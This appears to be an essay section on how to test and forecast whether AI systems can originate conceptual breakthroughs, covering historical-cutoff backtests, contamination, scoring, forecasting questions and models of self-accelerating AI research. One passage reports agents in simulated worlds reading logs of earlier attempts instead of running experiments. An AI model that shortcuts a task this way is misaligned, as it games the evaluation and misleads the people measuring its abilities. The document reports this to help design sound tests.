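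## Testing models on discoveries after their knowledge ends

Testing models on open problems takes years, because nobody knows at first which ideas will matter. A backtest is faster because it uses a discovery whose importance is already clear. Researchers give a model only what people knew before the discovery, set it the problem and see whether it reaches the same idea. The idea would be new only to the model, but reaching it would be enough to refute a claim that models can't make such discoveries.

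Demis Hassabis has proposed the best-known version as a test of human-level AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Wolf similarly suggested, in a postscript to his essay on AI models as obedient students, testing a model on a recent discovery it should not know about to see whether it starts asking the right questions.

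To run a version of this test on machine learning, researchers could train a model on text up to 2016 and ask it for 1,000 ideas for better architectures. A second model, without that cutoff, could then check whether any came close to the transformer.

### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have built models that could be used for Hassabis's kind of test. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computing machine Alan Turing described in 1936, but they report no results from such tests.

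One experiment tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from a few examples in the prompt. The models occasionally succeeded, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This may show some grasp of inverse operations, but it is far easier than discovering general relativity.

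Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*. Michael Hla built a still smaller one, Machina Mirabilis, specifically to see whether a model could work out modern physics from text written before 1900. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that he filtered out references to Einstein, relativity and quantum mechanics.

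The table gives estimates of each model's training computation from the formula *C* = 6 × *N* × *D*, assuming one pass through the training text. It includes GPT-3, from 2020, for comparison.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² |
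| GPT-3 | 2019 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ |

Even talkie was trained with only about a fifteenth of GPT-3's computation, and nobody expects GPT-3 to discover general relativity. Old text is also of poor quality because it has to be scanned from paper. In an experiment by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But talkie's text is mainly English, and much of the physics Einstein relied on was in German.

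*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930 and found a further weakness. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answer, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write the answer themselves. A backtest requires models to write their own answers, so we would learn almost nothing about Premise 2 if one of today's historical models failed one.

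### Ideas compared with later papers

Most backtests so far use ordinary models, restrict what they can search and compare their ideas with papers published later.

In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a Llama model generate 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of the ideas, the model started from a published paper and could search the literature from before June 2023. For the other half, it got only the topic's name. Software then measured each idea's similarity to 27,589 papers from the next 30 months and counted a score of at least 0.96 as a match. Of the ideas based on the literature, 81% matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% of the others.

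These rates are far too high to count as rates of discovery. The average idea in the first group matched nine papers, which suggests that it belonged to a busy line of work rather than anticipating a particular advance. Nearly all the similarity scores fell between 0.91 and 0.98, and almost every idea would have matched if the threshold had been 0.93. The score also doesn't account for whether an idea had been published before June 2023, so a copy of an old paper could match later papers that built on it.

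The dates are also a problem, because the model's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the literature cutoff. This gap makes leakage more likely, since the training data may include some of the papers the model seemed to predict, yet Jiang treats it as a safety margin. One of Jiang's best examples is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a widely cited method for guiding image generators with pictures, but the IP-Adapter paper appeared in August 2023, before the training data ended.

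Ideas that another AI model rated as more novel tended to score lower on Jiang's measure (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that AI judges overrate ideas that merely sound novel. This may be right, but the measure gives higher scores to ideas that resemble published papers, so ideas that really were novel would also score lower, as Jiang acknowledges.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) used a stricter definition of a match. They had a model rewrite the abstracts of 1,214 papers accepted by the 2025 ICLR conference as problems that gave no hint of the solution. Other models then proposed solutions without searching the literature, and revised them in response to criticism. An AI judge considered over 70% of the best system's proposals feasible and complete, but at most 19% matched the published approach.

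One problem was to build a memory that retrieves hierarchical data from partial cues. Two models independently found the published solution, storing the data in a curved space that has room for branching trees. Researchers already used such spaces for hierarchies, so the problem hinted at the solution. Another problem was to speed up agents that work step by step. The paper adapted a technique from computer processors, which predict their next steps and start them early. The models missed this and suggested routine optimisations, such as saving earlier results. This counts somewhat against Bradley's expectation that models would be good at connecting distant fields.

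The prompt may be part of the problem. IdeaScientist searches only literature from before 2026, and one of its agents looks for mechanisms that solved a similar problem elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues let this agent search beyond the problem's own field, the share of proposals that adapted a mechanism from a different setting rose from 36% to 67%. But the adaptations were mostly fairly obvious. A separate score for how hard the central idea was to derive from earlier work rose only from 33.5 to 35.7 out of 100.

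Liu and colleagues' main scores measure novelty and quality, not how often proposals anticipated later papers. If many proposals had done so, their novelty scores should have dropped when the judge could compare them with those papers. The trained system's novelty score fell only from 68.3 to 67.3. The judge saw only the closest papers, so this is weak evidence that close matches were uncommon.

### A backtest for the transformer

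The transformer would be a better target than general relativity. Far more digital text survives from before 2017 than from before 1911, the original experiments are cheap to run by today's standards, and researchers can score the results with a standard translation test.

#### Cutoff and literature

The organisers would train a new model on text up to 31 December 2016, about five months before the transformer paper appeared. They should use only copies of web pages archived by then, because a page with an old date may contain later edits. The model could search all the machine-learning papers and code from the period, including the 2016 work on self-attention.

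The model would also need to reason well. The organisers could train it on mathematics and programming problems, much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, because these problems contain almost no information about later architectures.

A second model with a cutoff at the end of 2014 would have a harder task, since attention was then only a few months old. The organisers could also test this model on residual connections and diffusion, both published in 2015.

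#### Wording of the problem

A test question can give away much of the answer. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses general relativity to argue that language models lack a way to form new explanatory hypotheses. He concedes that a model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but thinks forming those assumptions was the hard part, as The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains. Little in the data suggested them, since the one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet.

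The organisers could therefore use three versions of the question, each in separate runs:

- **Open:** Which change to neural networks for language would improve them most?
- **Problem:** Recurrent translation systems are slow to train and have trouble connecting distant words. Design a better system.
- **Hint:** Could a translation system work without recurrence?

The second version should provide the main result because it poses the problem the transformer's inventors started with. The organisers should take its wording from papers published before the cutoff to keep hindsight out. The third version gives away Uszkoreit's central idea, so it mostly tests whether a model can make that idea work. Some runs should include a false lead, such as asking whether a system could work without an encoder. If the model pursues every suggestion equally, its success with the real hint means less.

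The first version comes closest to what Wolf wants. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) observes that in most automated research systems, the human operator chooses the question or the choice is implicit in a prompt. It proposes testing that choice separately, by comparing the questions a system generates with literature published after a cutoff.

#### Experiments and scoring

The smaller of the two original transformers trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours. With 10,000 hours on the same kind of GPU, the agent could do about 100 such runs, or many more small ones. The agent should use software from 2016 as well, because current versions of PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, include a ready-made transformer.

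Judges need a scoring scheme that the organisers have fixed in advance. One possibility is:

| What the proposal contains | Points |
|---|---|
| Self-attention replaces both recurrence and convolution throughout the system | 5 (3 if only in the encoder or only in the decoder) |
| A way to represent word order | 2 |
| Several attention calculations in parallel | 2 |
| Scaling the scores to suit the length of the keys | 1 |

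A proposal would count as a match only if it earned full marks in the first two rows, because a model that used self-attention without information about word order would translate badly. Points in the other rows would count only if the proposal also earned points in the first. A recurrent network with some self-attention added would score zero, because such networks already existed.

Two experts would score each proposal without knowing where it came from. The organisers should mix in proposals that randomly recombine other 2016 methods, to measure how often the judges mistake such a proposal for the transformer.

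### Contamination

A backtest can leak the answer if the model finds it while searching or has already learned it in training. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) sets out a procedure that completely controls the search, but acknowledges that the training data of existing models remains an unsolved threat.

In *InquiTree* (2026), every model tested except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on research problems from papers published after its knowledge cutoff than on problems from earlier papers. The paper interprets the drop as a failure to extrapolate, but familiarity with the earlier papers could equally have inflated those scores, or the later problems could have been harder.

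Training a model from scratch helps, but it is hard to keep modern information out of a collection of old text. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but talkie still contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Modern introductions to old books and wrong dates can cause this, and some newer software for reading scanned pages inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, which could also introduce modern habits. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by restricting TypewriterLM's training answers to vocabulary from historical documents.

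Leaks are easier to detect than to prevent. Luo and colleagues built a set of 2,344 historical events to test their model's knowledge and check whether it stops at the cutoff. For the transformer test, the organisers could also measure how well the model predicts the text of the 2017 paper's abstract. If it predicts that abstract much better than others from the same month, they should suspect a leak.

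ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tests agents in simulated worlds instead of on historical discoveries. The agents have to discover each world's rules by experiment, and no training text contains those rules. In early runs, however, agents that could see old logs sometimes looked through previous attempts instead of running experiments. The organisers of a backtest would also need to wipe the workspace between runs to prevent this. Simulated worlds can't fully replace backtests, because discovering a rule that somebody programmed may not require a new concept.

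### Too many guesses

A model that may submit 1,000 ideas can succeed by luck. If each has a 0.2% chance of matching the transformer by accident, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^1000

or about 86%. A success would then show little more than that the model can produce a lot of varied text.

The model may consider as many ideas as it likes but can submit only five, ranked in order of preference. This limit lowers the chance of an accidental match to about 1%, or 0.2% if only the first idea counts. It also makes the model choose among its ideas, as researchers must.

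Repeating the test makes an accidental match more likely. A developer who runs it 50 times and reports the best result has about a 39% chance of one, even with only five ideas per run. The organisers should therefore announce the number of runs beforehand and publish all of them. Testing several discoveries gives stronger evidence than repeating the test on one. With 20 discoveries and a 1% chance of an accidental match on each, three or more accidental matches would happen only about once in 1,000 such tests.

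### What success and failure would establish

Suppose a model with no detectable leak puts a transformer near the top of its list when asked the second version of the question. This would be strong evidence against the claim that conceptual breakthroughs are beyond present systems, and so against Premise 2. People would have supplied the problem, but the transformer's inventors also started from a known problem.

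Hindsight would still help the model a little, because the organisers would have chosen a problem they knew had a good solution within the budget. Researchers in 2016 didn't know that. If the model succeeded only with the hint, the result would show that it can develop a bold idea it is given, but not that it can come up with one.

Failure would prove much less, because the model might be too weak. To check this, the organisers should train a second model with the same design and amount of text but no cutoff. If that model can't describe a working transformer either, the test is too hard for a model of that size, regardless of its capacity for new ideas.

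Most researchers failed this test too. Suppose 200 groups (an invented number) were working on neural translation at the start of 2017, and only one found the transformer. A system as good as the average group would succeed in about one run in 200, so it would have a 61% chance of failing all of 100 runs. A backtest on one breakthrough therefore can't show that a system is worse than people unless it includes a very large number of runs.

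The most serious objection is that a good idea scores zero if it differs from the historical one. This could matter a lot, since most of the proposals that the judge accepted from the best system in Mishra and colleagues' results differed from the published solution. In a separate blind study, 20 experts compared models' proposals with published solutions to newer problems. When they had a preference, they judged the model's proposal the better solution 73.5% of the time. But nobody had built the models' proposals, and their advantage might disappear when somebody did, as it did in Si's experiment.

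In machine learning, the organisers can build a system from each of the five submitted ideas, train it and compare it with the best translation systems of 2016. An idea that beat them by as much as the transformer did, with no more computation, would count as a success even if it didn't resemble a transformer. The organisers also have far more computing power than anyone had in 2017, so they could train the most promising designs at 100 times the original scale and find ideas whose advantage appears only in larger models.

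## What forecasters can ask and infer

Backtests cover only ideas that people have already had, so to study new ideas researchers can write forecasting questions, collect predictions and wait. A usable question specifies an event, a date, a rule for assigning credit and a judge. "Will AI ever be truly original?" is too vague, because two people could watch the same events and still disagree about the answer.

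### Three questions

A question resolves when its judge declares the answer. The three draft questions below range from an early indicator, which could resolve fairly soon, to a full conceptual breakthrough. The early indicator uses the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that 77 records since May 2024 had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4.

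| | Early indicator | Adopted method | Conceptual breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent originates a speedrun change that restructures a published component or adds a new one, and that cuts the time by at least 5% on its own | An AI system originates a training method or architectural component that three unrelated organisations use in released models with over 100 billion parameters | An AI system originates an idea that changes which methods or problems the field works on |
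| Date | Record set by the end of 2027 | Third adoption by the end of 2029 | Idea published by the end of 2030; judged at the end of 2032 and again at the end of 2035 |
| Evidence | Repeated runs with and without the change | The organisations' technical reports | A random sample of conference papers from before and after the idea |
| Judge | Three outside researchers | Five outside researchers | Nine outside researchers, of whom six must agree |

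In all three questions, credit goes to whoever first stated the decisive step without being given it, as shown by a provenance record. If a company keeps its records private, the question should resolve as "unknown", because a forecaster who predicted "no" shouldn't win just because nobody could check.

The organisers should name the judges in advance and exclude anyone who works for an AI company. The judges should decide how new and important an idea is before they learn who had it. Otherwise a judge who doubts that machines can be creative may set a higher standard for them.

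Two known cases illustrate how the questions would resolve. Muon, an optimizer that people developed during the speedrun in October 2024, cut the record time by 21%. Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Arcee Trinity, which have 355 billion to a trillion parameters, were later trained with it. If an agent had invented Muon, the first two questions would resolve "yes". The third would probably resolve "no", since Muon is another optimizer in the usual training loop. For diffusion models, the third question would have resolved "no" after two years and "yes" after five, which is why there is a second judging date.

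A "no" on the third question is ambiguous, because people may not have produced a breakthrough either. The organisers should therefore also ask forecasters how many breakthroughs the judges will recognise from any source, which is relevant to how often new concepts appear. They should then ask what share of those breakthroughs will come from AI, which is relevant to Premise 2.

### Citations, prizes and records

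It would be much cheaper to replace the judges with something easy to count, but the obvious candidates are poor measures of conceptual breakthroughs.

Citations measure influence, and an influential paper can be wrong, as the first advice on dividing a computing budget was. Citation counts also rise when people and machines write more papers, whether or not researchers discover more. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that the yearly number of preprints had grown fastest in artificial intelligence. But papers did not seem to contain more results, as measured by figures, tables and theorems.

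Prizes take even longer than citations, and the share of Nobel Prizes that go to work from the previous 20 years has fallen. The major scientific prizes also go to people, so their rules would determine in advance the answer to any question that depended on an AI system winning one.

Benchmark records are quick and objective, but a large gain can come from a shallow change. On AlgoTune, a test of making programs faster, an agent achieved one of the largest speedups, 142-fold, by replacing plain Python code with calls to a standard linear algebra library. In the speedrun, combining several known techniques gave a 32% speedup, more than Muon did. Upgrading PyTorch gave 8%, the same as adapting a connection pattern from computer vision, which Cunningham and Shetty count as a deep contribution.

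They found four speedrun records that contributors had credited partly to AI systems. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls and gained about 1.2%. Another combined two operations on the graphics processor and gained about 0.9%. The early-indicator question therefore requires both a structural change, to exclude ordinary engineering, and a 5% gain, to exclude novelties that hardly help.

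### What five years of silence would show

Suppose the field has 0.4 conceptual breakthroughs a year, roughly the historical rate. A forecaster gives a 50% probability to the hypothesis that AI originates none of them and 50% to the hypothesis that it originates half. Five years then pass without an AI-originated breakthrough.

If AI originates half, its breakthroughs come at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the forecaster should expect one in five years. If breakthroughs occur independently of one another, the chance of seeing none is

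e^(−0.2 × 5) = e^−1 ≈ 0.37

If AI originates none, the chance of seeing none is 1. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the hypothesis that made the actual outcome more likely:

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.37) ≈ 0.73

The forecaster should therefore raise the probability that AI originates none of the breakthroughs from 50% to about 73%. That is a meaningful change, but the evidence should not shock someone who thought AI originated half of them.

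The evidence is weaker when ideas take time to be recognised. If recognition takes two years, nobody can yet recognise an idea from the last two of the five years, so only the first three count.

| Assumption | Visible AI breakthroughs expected in five years | Chance of seeing none | Probability of "AI originates none" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI originates half; immediate recognition | 1 | 37% | 73% |
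| AI originates half; recognition takes two years | 0.6 | 55% | 65% |
| The same, but half of AI's breakthroughs lack usable records | 0.3 | 74% | 57% |
| AI originates a tenth; recognition takes two years | 0.12 | 89% | 53% |

Each row starts with even odds between its assumption and "AI originates none". In the last row, five years without a recognized AI-originated breakthrough would barely change the forecaster's odds. Even if breakthroughs were recognized immediately, a forecaster would need nearly 15 years without one from AI to be 95% confident that AI originates none rather than half.

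Secrecy makes a lack of announced breakthroughs even weaker evidence that none have occurred. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects data on discovery rates in several fields. Discovery has sped up sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results, but shows no dramatic change for optimisations. However, the data include only public discoveries, and AI companies may well be keeping others secret, since a new architecture is worth a lot of money.

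The calculation also assumes that AI systems originate half of all breakthroughs from the first year on, but the systems change from year to year. If they only became capable of originating breakthroughs after three years, and recognition took another two, the five years without a recognized AI breakthrough would be no evidence about the systems at the end of the period.

A forecaster can learn more by counting human breakthroughs than by counting years. If AI originates half of all breakthroughs, each has a 50% chance of coming from a person, whereas if AI originates none, they all come from people. A forecaster who starts with both hypotheses at 50% should raise the probability that AI originates none to 67% after one human breakthrough and no AI breakthroughs, to 80% after two and to 94% after four. If neither people nor AI produce a breakthrough in five years, the probability should stay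 at 50%, because both hypotheses assume the same total rate. The 73% estimate is for a forecaster who doesn't know how many breakthroughs people had.

### What one case would show

A single well-documented breakthrough originated by an AI system would refute the claim that human ingenuity is strictly necessary, no matter how long AI systems had gone without producing one. It would not show that machines come up with ideas more cheaply or better than people do.

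The documentation could be wrong, because the answer might have leaked into the training data or a researcher might have suggested the key step in a conversation that nobody saved. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such a mistake produces a convincing but false case within five years. If breakthroughs are recognized immediately, the hypothesis that AI originates half of them implies at least a 63% chance of a genuine case in that time. Starting from even odds, one reported case then lowers the probability that AI originates none to about 7%. If the chance of a false case is 20%, that probability falls only to about 22%. Good provenance records are valuable because they keep the chance of a false case low.

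One case is weaker evidence of how common AI breakthroughs are. With a two-year recognition delay, the chance of at least one visible case in five years is 45% if AI originates half of breakthroughs and 11% if it originates a tenth. A first case would therefore favour "half" over "a tenth" by about four to one, which isn't enough to overturn a strong prior opinion.

### Published forecasts

The best-known forecasts concern the automation of AI research, and their definitions vary a good deal. Clark published his in May 2026. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, a March 2026 newsletter issue, reported a target from Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers an April and May survey of AI scientists, economists, others and "superforecasters",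 people with an unusually good record of prediction. METR (2025) and the institute ran an earlier pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters.

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | A frontier model can train its own successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027; 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Cotra | Full automation of AI research and development | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| OpenAI | A "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" | Target of March 2028; no probability |
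| METR pilot | Effective compute grows three times as fast | By 2029, 20% (median expert) or 8% (median superforecaster) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

Much of the gap between Clark's dates and the institute's comes from their different definitions, since a system could train its successor and still be a mediocre lawyer. The institute's panel also includes people who expect slower progress in general, so the definitions probably don't explain the whole gap.

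None of the three forecasts about automated research would settle Premise 2. Clark acknowledges that his event could happen through scaling, better data and tuning, without a new concept. He first describes the event as a system that "could plausibly" build its successor, but near the end of his essay the system is able to build it. A judge could resolve the first version from test results, while the second seems to require a successor that a system has actually trained. A careful question would have to exclude a proof of concept with a smaller model, which Clark thinks may come within a year or two.

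His odds also imply that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2027, he should put the chance of it happening in 2028 at 30/70, or about 43%.

Clark overstates what a miss by the end of 2028 would show. He thinks it would reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach, but his own numbers imply a 40% chance of a miss. Suppose he started with a 20% belief in such a deficiency and was sure it would prevent the event. Ordinary delay must then account for the other 20 points. After a miss, the two explanations would be equally likely, so his belief in a deficiency should rise only to 50%.

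OpenAI's target has no probability attached and no outside judge. Pachocki had also promised "AI research interns" by September 2026, and that month OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal, by its own definition and measurements. Without rules written in advance, there is no way to tell whether an independent judge would have agreed. Cotra's deadline is the nearest. By Anthropic's count, all of its own research in August 2026 involved humans.

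The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) addresses the mechanism more directly. Its panel predicted how growing use of AI would affect AI research and the leading companies, answering questions designed to draw out views on whether AI-driven improvements could lead to an explosion in capabilities. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of late dates, though benchmark results are weak evidence about AI's ability to come up with new concepts.

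Surveys can also mislead through their wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each of three descriptions of AI progress: slow, moderate or rapid. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 30% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after readers objected. A question about conceptual breakthroughs would be even more prone to this problem, because experts could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether to call it a breakthrough.

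### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

Some forecasts come from models that simulate how AI research speeds itself up. These models usually represent ideas with a single number.

Jaffe and Sherburn write that in the AI Futures Model, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the pace of progress after AI has fully automated coding depends heavily on how fast research taste improves as AI systems grow more capable. If taste improves fast enough, the model produces a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last.

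Forecasters had used judgement to set how fast taste improves. The settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, imply that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this with their *TasteVal* estimate of one doubling every 4.6 points. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, taste would rise fourfold at the slower rate and elevenfold at the faster one. Jaffe and Sherburn then ran 10,000 simulations, with the other settings drawn from Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimates.

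| Result | Kokotajlo's rate | *TasteVal* rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

In calendar terms, the median moves from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, and it depends on three main assumptions:

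- The recent rate continues. It dates only from December 2025, and before that a doubling took 15.7 points.
- The parts of taste that *TasteVal* leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast as the parts it measures.
- Taste improves as fast in frontier research, which uses huge numbers of chips in parallel, as in tasks that run on one.

The measured rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original 8. The speed-up appears only in the computing time models need. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

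The second assumption matters most for Premise 2. *TasteVal* measures taste by how much computation it saves, which is sensible for skill at a fixed problem. But this implies that enough computing power can make up for any lack of taste, and people who believe in conceptual breakthroughs deny that. The model may therefore forecast the speed of known lines of research reasonably well and still be wrong about what happens when they run out.

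### When research no longer needs people

Cunningham and colleagues left research taste for future work when they estimated that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn added it to their model. With both sets of estimates, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

*g* × *K* + 0.151 × *E* > 0.154

*K* is the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, and *E* is the share spent on experiments they direct. *g* is the gain in the AI researchers' work from one more point on the capabilities index. Cunningham and colleagues put this gain at 0.15 to 0.3. The 0.151 is the corresponding gain from better experimental taste.

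Suppose *g* is 0.25. If a laboratory employs no people and splits its spending equally between AI researchers and experiments, the total is 0.20, which is well above the threshold. If it instead spends a third on people and splits the rest equally between AI researchers and experiments, the total is 0.13 and the acceleration fades.

So the result depends on whether laboratories still need people, which is the point in dispute. Spending is also an odd measure of that need. Under the model's assumptions, an input's importance equals its share of the cost, which is a fair guide to what a little more of it would add. But a researcher with an idea as important as the transformer might account for only a thousandth of a laboratory's budget. That person would seem almost irrelevant in the model, because it measures the effect of small changes and not the effect of having nobody with ideas.

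### Low apples and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty's model does distinguish easy improvements from deep ones. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly, while agents pick faster but only up to a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is

*L* × e^(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − *L*) × e^(−*h*)

where *L* is the share within the agents' reach, and *h* and *a* measure how much picking people and agents have done. Suppose *L* is 0.6. If people do nothing, agents can reduce the remaining share from 100% to 40%, but no further, however long they run. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, agents can reduce the remaining share from 50% to 20%.

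In this model, a new generation of agents causes a one-off jump, followed by diminishing returns until people find something deeper or a better AI model arrives. Adding a second agent helps less than hiring a second person, because both agents go after the same easy improvements. This pattern fits the speedrun records and a two-day experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. He called the improvements real but not groundbreaking.

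Jaffe and Sherburn cite Cunningham and Shetty for the claim that proposing novel ideas autonomously is key to a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty actually make a more conditional claim, that the outcome depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain undiscovered. If there are plenty, each generation of agents can find enough of them to build a more capable successor, and the process can sustain itself without deep ideas. If simple improvements are scarce, the process stalls unless agents can find deep ones. Nobody knows how many simple improvements are left, and the answer probably differs between parts of the field. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find it relatively hard to improve the initial training of large models, because it costs so much to learn whether a change works at full scale.

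Cunningham and colleagues show how a bottleneck in one part can stall overall progress. Suppose a training run costs 100 units, 50 that depend on the architecture and 50 that depend on code that agents can optimise. If agents cut the cost of their half tenfold, the total falls to 55. Another tenfold cut saves only 4.5 more units. Progress looks explosive at first, then nearly stops until somebody improves the architecture.

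They think an acceleration in such narrow, easily checked work is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, but they don't rule out that the first could lead to the second. For example, an agent trying only to raise a benchmark score might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would be a conceptual breakthrough.
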